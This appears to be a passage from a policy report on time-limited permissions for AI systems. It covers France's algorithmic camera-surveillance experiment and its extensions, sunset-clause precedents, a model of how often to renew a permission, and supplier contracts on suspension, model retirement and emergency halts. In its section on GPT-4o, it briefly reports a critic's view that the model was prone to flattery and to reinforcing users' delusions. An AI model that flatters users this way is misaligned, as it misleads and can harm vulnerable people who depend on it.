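France combined a temporary law, short permits under that law, and an independent evaluation before the law expired. In May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, Parliament authorised an experiment in which software analysed live images from surveillance cameras and alerted an operator to certain events. A decree listed eight such events, including abandoned objects, fires and people entering closed areas. The law banned facial recognition and required that people be able to interrupt the software at any time. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the law with reservations in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023).

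The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. It covered sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Each use needed a permit from the prefect, the state's local representative. Permits lasted a month and could be renewed, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the upper house of Parliament.

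Such short permits can be hard to challenge. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, cites an order for two Paris stations that appeared on 6 May 2024 and took effect the next day. The order lasted a week, so it could have expired before a judge heard an objection.

The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software 47 times, on about 800 cameras, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. The Sénat summarised the results as follows.

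| What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| People in closed areas, movement in the wrong direction, overcrowding | Generally satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects, weapons | Uneven, with weapons tested only in Cannes |
| Fires, people who had fallen | Very poor |

Opponents wrote in another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that the software had mistaken car headlights for a fire and homeless people for abandoned objects.

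The alerts led to eight interventions on the ground, seven by SNCF and one by the Paris police, or one for roughly every €110,000 spent. The Sénat cautions that interventions are an incomplete measure, because an alert can also help an operator rule out a danger. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026), Stéphane Peu, who reviewed security at the Games for the lower house, cited only one case in which the software had been useful, that of a lost mushroom picker.

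The Olympics were also a poor test because the streets were full of police who could spot trouble themselves. Most of the other events lasted only two or three days. Users couldn't choose their software, and the interior ministry had ruled out systems that learn as they work.

The independent Comité d'évaluation delivered its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), in January 2025, two months before the law expired. According to the Sénat, the committee called the software's usefulness "limited but real" and found that neither its design nor its use infringed civil liberties. It also criticised the operators' training and thought the notices to the public were not prominent enough.

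In February the Sénat concluded that these results justified neither making the software permanent nor abandoning it, and recommended an extension. If supporters of continuing had carried the burden of proof, as BTW Media proposes, an inconclusive result would have meant letting the law expire. The Sénat also asked that users help define how to measure performance, which suggests that the experiment had started without an agreed standard for success, so both sides could find support in the same report.

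### From two years to seven

Parliament first put the extension into a bill on transport security. The lower house gave the bill final approval on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the experiment was due to end (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports*, 2025). The Constitutional Council had not ruled by the end date, so the permission lapsed. On 24 April the Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, according to a submission to the Council by the anti-surveillance group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The experiment therefore stopped because of a rule about amendments, not because of its evaluation.

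The government tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the Alps. A supporter quoted in an Assemblée nationale record argued that the first trial had been too short, but that an experiment shouldn't go on too long. In December 2025, *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed an end date of 31 December 2026. A parliamentary committee rejected this and kept 31 December 2027. The bill was still in committee at that point, so the gap in the permission lasted at least eight months.

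In May 2026 senators voted to extend the experiment a second time, from 2027 to 31 December 2030, as part of a wider law-and-order bill known as RIPOST (Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*). The socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie listed the software's failures and accused the government of making the experiment permanent by stealth. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable because operators can't watch every screen. The experiment had been legal again for five months at most, so the senators can't have had many new results to consider.

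The RIPOST law also extends the experiment from events to buildings and public places that face a particular risk. The Senate's wording, which appears in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, would have made a permit for such a place last as long as the permit for the cameras. On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld the extension but limited each permit to three months, renewable, for places under permanent threat. The transport minister has named the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's main station as possible sites, according to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026).

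The law took its final form on 18 August. Clubic reports that lawyers were still waiting in October for the minister's list of sites. La Quadrature du Net says in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether the evaluation committee will continue. It also objects that prefects can renew the three-month permits for as long as a threat lasts. A separate Senate bill from May 2026, listed in the Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026), would put the software into general use.

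A trial planned for less than two years may now last, with a gap, for more than seven. The end dates still led to a candid public evaluation, interrupted the trial, and made ministers defend it in Parliament twice more. But each extension came before there was good evidence that the software worked, and the second became law 16 months before the deadline that was supposed to force a decision.

In France, using an AI system after its legal permission has expired, or without ever having one, has legal consequences if somebody enforces the rules. In January 2026 the country's highest administrative court sided with the data-protection authority against the city of Nice, ruling that no law allowed systematic algorithmic analysis of camera images.

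### Real review or routine renewal?

French police began an earlier surveillance trial in 2007, a two-year test of automatic number-plate readers, and a ministerial order made the readers permanent in 2009, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026).

American surveillance law has a longer record with expiring powers. Sixteen powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. The government used one of these two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden had revealed the programme by the time the power came up for renewal again in 2015. The power expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a law that restored it in a narrower form and ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal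 and the power lapsed, though investigators could still use it in cases already under way. The end date had little effect in 2006, when few people outside the government knew how it would use the power, but a large effect after its use became public.

MPs renewed Britain's temporary coronavirus powers at all three six-monthly votes. The first vote, in September 2020, followed a debate of about 90 minutes and passed by 330 to 24. The second passed by 484 to 76. MPs had to keep or reject all the powers together, so keeping the popular ones meant accepting the rest. BTW Media recommends deciding on each provision separately for this reason. The reviews still had some effect, since ministers dropped about a dozen provisions around the time of the second vote.

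American states have applied sunset clauses to whole agencies. About three dozen states adopted general sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, and several later repealed or suspended them because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its system and has a permanent commission with its own staff do the reviews. The state has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977, but most reviews have ended with the agency continuing under amended rules.

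This evidence consists of counts and case histories, which can't show whether a high renewal rate reflects careless review or measures that deserved to continue. A better study would compare similar measures with and without end dates, and check whether reviewers changed the terms when the evidence was unfavourable. Permissions for AI systems are too new for such a comparison.

A sunset clause changes what happens if nobody acts, and it also gives a measure's critics a fixed date to prepare for. The Patriot Act's history supports this. The main objection is that calling a risky measure temporary makes it easier to pass. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, in which each extension looks minor beside the last one. France's experience fits that description, although supporters of the French measure could fairly reply that a trial with 29 days of Olympic use was too short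 to be conclusive.

Businesses object that a hospital that may lose its software in six months has less reason to train staff or adapt its procedures, so the trial may understate what the software could do. Repeated renewals also favour whoever can afford to take part in all of them, usually the supplier.

### How long should a permission last?

A simple model shows the trade-off between the cost of renewing and the cost of waiting. Suppose each renewal costs K. Problems arise at a rate of λ a year, and each costs L a year until the next renewal, when reviewers find and fix it. If the term is T years, the operator pays for 1/T renewals a year. A problem can begin at any point in the term, so on average it lasts for half of it. The total cost per year is:

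K/T + λLT/2

A longer term reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

T = √(2K/λL)

Suppose a renewal costs $200,000, a problem arises once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and an undetected problem costs $5 million a year. The best term is √0.4 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

| Term | Renewals, per year | Undetected problems, per year | Total |
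|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $800,000 | $125,000 | $925,000 |
| 7.6 months | $316,000 | $316,000 | $632,000 |
| 1 year | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| 3 years | $67,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,567,000 |

An annual renewal costs only about 11 per cent more than the best term, so a difference of a few months matters little. A three-year term costs two and a half times as much as the best term. The best term is inversely proportional to the square root of the damage a system does, so a system that does four times as much damage needs a term half as long.

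The model assumes that every review catches any existing problem. If reviewers notice a problem only half the time, it lasts one and a half terms on average instead of half a term. The best term then falls to about 4.4 months, and the yearly cost rises to about $1.1 million. If reviewers approve everything, renewals catch no problems however short the term, and the operator would save money by abolishing them. Review quality can therefore matter more than the interval between reviews.

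Monitoring lengthens the best term for a permission. If other checks catch three-quarters of problems as soon as they arise, that term doubles to about 15 months.

The model also leaves out the harm done when a useful system lapses by mistake, and it includes only damage that builds up steadily. An agent that can lose $5 million in an afternoon needs an emergency stop, however often its permission comes up for renewal. Operators may also behave better as a review approaches. Some harms, such as a wrongful arrest, continue after the software has been fixed.

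For AI, the cost model's most serious omission is that the system can change during the term. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for the British public sector, warns that an AI system has no final version to validate against, and says an update to the underlying model may be a reason to reassess the risks. If the developer updates the AI model one month into a 7.6-month term and introduces a fault that costs $5 million a year, the fault would cost about $2.75 million by the next renewal, compared with about $1.6 million for the average problem in the cost model.

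A permission could instead end on its date or at the next significant update, whichever comes first. But if the developer released monthly updates and each needed a full renewal, the renewals would cost $2.4 million a year. A cheaper rule is to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and require an early full renewal only if the results get worse. The shop could use 500 old complaints with known correct answers as the test cases. It would also need to know when the model had changed. The AI Act already requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance may not count as substantial.

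*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes putting both kinds of limit into a digital certificate. The certificate would name the permitted use, any conditions and the expiry date, and its issuer could revoke it early after an incident or a change in the model's behaviour or the law. Cloud companies and insurers could check it automatically. A payment company could also check it and refuse refund requests from an agent whose certificate had expired, so the expiry date would be enforced technically, unlike those of most permissions.

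The scheme is only a blueprint, and its scoring needs work. A system passes if its scores for risk, alignment, side effects, control and auditability all reach a threshold. But Saparning defines the risk score as the expected harm, so read literally, a more dangerous system would pass more easily. Reversing that scale would be simple. It would be much harder to find somebody with the authority to issue the certificates, and to persuade payment and cloud companies to refuse customers without one.

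## What do contracts provide for suspension, retirement and exit?

For most businesses that use AI, the contract with the model's supplier determines how much warning they get before a stop and who bears the cost. The standard terms let a developer stop a model quickly, and the customer bears most of the resulting losses.

### When a developer may cut off a customer

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses allows OpenAI to suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer has broken the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if a suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but it can act without warning where necessary. It must also try to "narrowly tailor" a suspension to the emergency and to restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the problem.

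Anthropic's terms list more reasons for suspension. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* reproduces the clause as it stood in May 2026. Anthropic may suspend a customer if there is a risk to Anthropic's services, if the customer breaks certain rules, if the law prohibits the service, if serving the customer would cause "a material increase in the cost", or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Those rules include a policy on supported countries, according to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* shows that the version dated 17 June 2025 was still posted on 21 October 2026.

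Some details in the following table come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), an earlier version with an almost identical suspension clause.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a suspension | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand | Reasonable efforts to give written notice (2024 text) |
| Liability for a suspension | No special exclusion, but the general limits apply | None (May 2026 text) |
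| General limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with no lost profits | The same (2024 text) |
| Ending the contract early | After a serious breach that the customer hasn't fixed within 30 days, or insolvency | At any time with 30 days' notice |

Anthropic can also end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas. Cloud companies reserve similar powers. Amazon's standard agreement has long let AWS suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, without service credits for the lost time.

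A provider's standard terms may override a negotiated contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the customer's agreement if the two conflict. A business that has negotiated a longer notice period should therefore also get a written promise that its own contract will prevail.

### How long a model stays available

Under its retirement policy as of November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten all these periods if safety or legal compliance requires it. An earlier version of the policy page, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases.

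Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft's undated *Model retirements* gives the same minimum for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft also guarantees at each model's launch that it won't retire the model before a named date, normally a year later, so the shop would know from the start that it could run its refund agent for a year without changing models, barring an emergency.

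The retirement date that applies to a customer is the one set by the supplier it buys access from, which may differ from the date for the developer's own products. Patel (2026), a customer posting on Microsoft's support forum, had seen two retirement dates for the same family of models and needed to switch before a live system went down. The accepted answer explained that ChatGPT's date didn't apply to Azure. DigitalOcean, which resells access to other companies' models, warns that it may change its retirement periods to match the developer's. Requests for a retired model return an error.

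The companies also use the same words differently. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, while Microsoft uses the word for a model that new customers can no longer get. OpenAI has used "sunset" to mean only that a model is no longer available, without implying that it might be renewed.

Even a six-month notice period may leave less time than it seems. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5 in June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead, and GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December. A business that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol then had to decide whether to start again with the newer model or move to one OpenAI no longer recommended.

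### GPT-4o, the model that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users who liked the older model's tone objected, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

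On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work. They got about six months, but only 15 days' notice of the final removal. The chief executive's public assurance of "ample" notice was not a contractual notice period and didn't specify a number of days.

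Businesses that used the model in other ways had different end dates.

| Where customers used GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| OpenAI's model service, ChatGPT version | 17 February 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, standard service | 31 March 2026 |
| Custom assistants of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's model service, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
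| OpenAI's model service, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* sets the later date for custom assistants. That date gave organisations another seven weeks to rebuild tools their staff shared.

OpenAI announced the last retirement in the table on 14 October 2026, three months beforehand, which looks shorter than its six-month minimum for generally available models. A user complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the shutdown comes "without required notice". OpenAI may regard the models as falling under one of its exceptions, but it gives no reason on its retirement page. A business that needs six months' notice should therefore put that period in its contract, so that it can at least claim a breach if it gets less.

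OpenAI justified retiring the model from ChatGPT by saying that few people still used it. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company's figure of 0.1 per cent of users a day, and points out that every extra model adds to the work of support and safety monitoring. But if 100 million people used ChatGPT in a day, 0.1 per cent would still be 100,000 people. The figure may also understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

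Some people thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to withdraw it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a critic named Terre, who argued that the model's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. On this view, users were fighting to keep the model because it was so good at pleasing them. That could justify an end date, but it is also a reason for a careful transition, because people who depend on a system emotionally may take its sudden removal badly. Anthropic has published a pilot support page for users moving between models.

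### What a deployer can ask for

A large customer can negotiate better terms than the standard ones. For the refund agent, the list might look like this.

| Subject | What to ask for | What the standard terms offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a halt | The developer blocks the agent's account when a named employee asks, at any hour | Nothing in OpenAI's or Anthropic's suspension clause |
| Response time | 15 minutes, with written confirmation | No deadline |
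| Fixed version | A dated version of the model that stays the same | OpenAI offers dated versions until they retire |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of any change that could affect refunds | OpenAI gives notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do |
| Transition help | Both models available for three months, with technical support | A recommended replacement, and sometimes paid capacity on the old model |
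| Data return | A copy of all logs and stored data before deletion | OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end |
| Tested fallback | A yearly drill that includes the supplier | No drill |
| End date | Access expires unless the shop renews it in writing, after reviewing the results | OpenAI's order form states whether the service renews automatically |

The right to order a halt is useful when the shop cannot revoke its own payment credential, for example because an attacker has taken over its systems or an employee cannot log in. The developer can then cut off the model from outside.

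Automatic renewal has the opposite effect to a sunset clause, because the agent continues if everyone forgets the date. OpenAI requires customers who don't want to renew to give at least 30 days' notice. If the shop's contract renews on 1 April and its board meets on 31 March to decide whether to keep the agent, the shop may already be committed to another term. The board needs to decide by the end of February.

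Leaving early can be expensive. If an update makes OpenAI's service materially worse, the customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. Any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment also falls due when the contract ends, unless the customer ends it "for cause". The agreement doesn't make clear whether a worse service counts as cause. Customers may want to clarify this before signing, because one that leaves with £200,000 of its commitment unpaid could owe the full amount.

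A small shop has little chance of changing these contract terms, but it can take some precautions on its own. It can choose a dated version of the model, export its logs every night, and set its own credential to expire on the same day as its board's permission. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so the shop's program could check for new dates every morning and warn the manager if it finds one.

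### Exit rules for public bodies and banks

Public bodies in the European Union can base their AI purchase contracts on voluntary model clauses, which a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for the rest. The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight and corrective action, into promises that the supplier makes to the buyer. A city that signs such a contract in 2026 can therefore enforce those promises more than a year before the Act's own rules for high-risk systems begin.

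But the clauses are only an attachment to a main contract, and they leave the buyer to set the terms on payment, liability and governing law. A public body that copies them without adding those terms won't know who pays if the supplier stops the system.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers computing services in general, so it applies when a bank runs an agent on a developer's model. If the service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the bank must be able to leave it without disrupting its business or breaking the law, and must have a documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed exit plan.

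DORA also requires the contract to oblige the supplier to return the bank's data in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier becomes insolvent. For critical or important functions, the contract must provide for an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves it to a competitor or in-house. A standard term that lets the supplier leave after 30 days would probably need changing if the bank needs six months to move.

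These rules are useful for an orderly exit but less so when an order makes it illegal for the supplier to continue, because a transition period in a contract can't override a legal ban. The bank then has to rely on the fallback it tested. DORA's testing requirement is therefore more useful in an emergency than its transition period, and businesses outside finance could copy it without waiting for a law.

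### When Washington told agencies to leave Anthropic

A customer may also have to leave a supplier whose models work well. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The dispute was about who controlled how the models were used. According to a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons.

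The Pentagon also tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supplier, using a procurement law that TechRound describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate blacklisting under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

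The phase-out shows how much the time allowed depends on the customer's reliance on the supplier. The government gave the department in dispute with Anthropic six months, three times the company's minimum notice for retiring a model. An agency told to stop at once would have needed another approved supplier already in place. In guidance from April 2025, the White House had told agencies to include protections against dependence on a single supplier in their AI contracts, including terms on moving their data, but older contracts might not have had these protections.

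The court rulings made planning harder. An agency could have paid for a migration that a judge then made unnecessary, or waited and run out of time if the government won on appeal. A sensible agency would have started with steps useful either way, such as listing its uses of Claude, exporting its data and testing a second model, and delayed the final switch until it had to make it. A ruling against a blacklist doesn't force an agency to keep buying from the company.

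### Who pays for a stop

Suppose the shop pays its developer £60,000 a year. The developer wrongly suspects it of fraud and suspends it for three days, which costs the shop £90,000 in temporary staff and lost sales. Under Anthropic's suspension clause, the shop gets nothing. Under OpenAI's agreement, it would first have to show that OpenAI had broken the contract. It couldn't claim the lost profits, and for its other losses it could get at most £60,000, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also let OpenAI suspend a prepaid balance.

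A late stop can cost the shop more. If the developer takes an hour to block the faulty agent after the shop asks, the cost is £480,000. Without an agreed response time, the shop will struggle to show that an hour was too long. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the model's output. If somebody harmed by the agent sues OpenAI over the shop's application, the shop must generally cover OpenAI's costs.

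When a government orders the stop, the developer usually owes nothing. Both companies' terms allow suspensions required by law, and Anthropic's 2024 terms excuse either side for events beyond its reasonable control. After the June withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Tech Jack Solutions attributes this to Forbes and says the dates are unconfirmed. It also warns that standard service guarantees typically don't cover government-ordered stops.

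A company that relies on an AI supplier may have guaranteed its own clients uninterrupted service. If so, it has taken on a risk that the supplier has refused to accept. Gartner expects business customers and insurers to ask such companies what happens if the supplier goes offline.

Making developers pay for every needless stop would be a mistake, because they might then hesitate in a real emergency. In the earlier example of a 9 per cent chance that an alarm was real, a needless stop cost $2 million and a missed emergency $100 million, so stopping was right at any chance above about 2 per cent. Now suppose the contract makes the developer pay c for a needless stop and h for a missed emergency. Judging only by its own costs, the developer will stop when the chance p exceeds:

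c / (c + h)

If the developer must pay the full $2 million for a needless stop but only $10 million of the $100 million loss from a missed emergency, it will wait to stop the system until the chance of an emergency is about 17 per cent. At 9 per cent it would let the system run, although stopping would be far cheaper for everyone overall. If it pays a tenth of the loss in both cases, $0.2 million and $10 million, the threshold returns to about 2 per cent. A contract can therefore limit both liabilities and still encourage the right decision, as long as it limits them in the same proportion. The calculation leaves out the developer's reputation and lost sales, which will also affect its choice.

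### A specimen clause

The following example clause shows how the shop and its supplier could put these points into plain words. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

> 1. **Halt.** The supplier will block the refund agent's access to the model within 15 minutes of a verified order from anyone on the customer's list, at any hour, and will confirm in writing when it has done so.
> 2. **Suspension by the supplier.** The supplier may suspend access only as far as necessary to prevent serious harm, end a serious breach or obey the law. It will give as much warning as it safely can. Within 24 hours it will state what would allow access to resume and, unless the law forbids it, the reason for the suspension.
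> 3. **Records.** After any stop, both sides will keep their logs for 90 days. The supplier will keep the model version in use, and will give the customer a copy of the customer's data within five days.
> 4. **Costs.** The customer pays no fees during a suspension that it did not cause. If the supplier had no reasonable grounds for a suspension, it pays the cost of the fallback, up to £50,000. If it carries out a halt order late, it pays the losses caused by the delay, up to £250,000.
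> 5. **Expiry.** Access ends on 31 March 2027 unless the customer has reviewed the agent's errors, complaints and refunds and then renewed in writing. Once access ends, the supplier will reject the agent's requests.
> 6. **Exit.** The supplier will give 180 days' notice before retiring the model, unless the law or a serious danger prevents this. For 60 days after access ends, it will answer questions about unfinished tasks and let the customer export its data.

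The halt clause gives the shop a second way to stop the agent, but the shop's own automatic limit still has to act first. The word "verified" is there to prevent a stranger from closing the refund desk with a phone call.

The suspension clause doesn't list higher costs as a reason to suspend, so the supplier can't stop the service merely because it has become less profitable. The clause also requires the supplier to say what would end the suspension. The American government gave no such statement when it imposed its controls in June.

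Keeping the model version that failed lets investigators reproduce the failure. A supplier might resist this for a large model, because storing the weights is cheap but running them again requires expensive hardware. The contract could require the supplier to make the version available for only a few days of tests.

The limits in the costs clause encourage the supplier to halt promptly, because a late suspension can cost it five times as much as an unjustified one. At £8,000 a minute, £250,000 covers a delay of about 31 minutes. A supplier that charges £60,000 a year may refuse to risk that much, or may raise its price. The clause requires no payment for a reasonable suspension that turns out to be needless, so the shop bears its own losses and may want insurance.

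The expiry clause makes the supplier as well as the shop responsible for the technical cutoff. If a forgotten copy of the agent is still running on 1 April, its requests will fail, but refunds it has already scheduled could still go out.

The exit clause helps with those leftovers. It makes an exception for law and serious danger, and no supplier could honestly promise to cover those cases, so the shop has to have a fallback it has tested.
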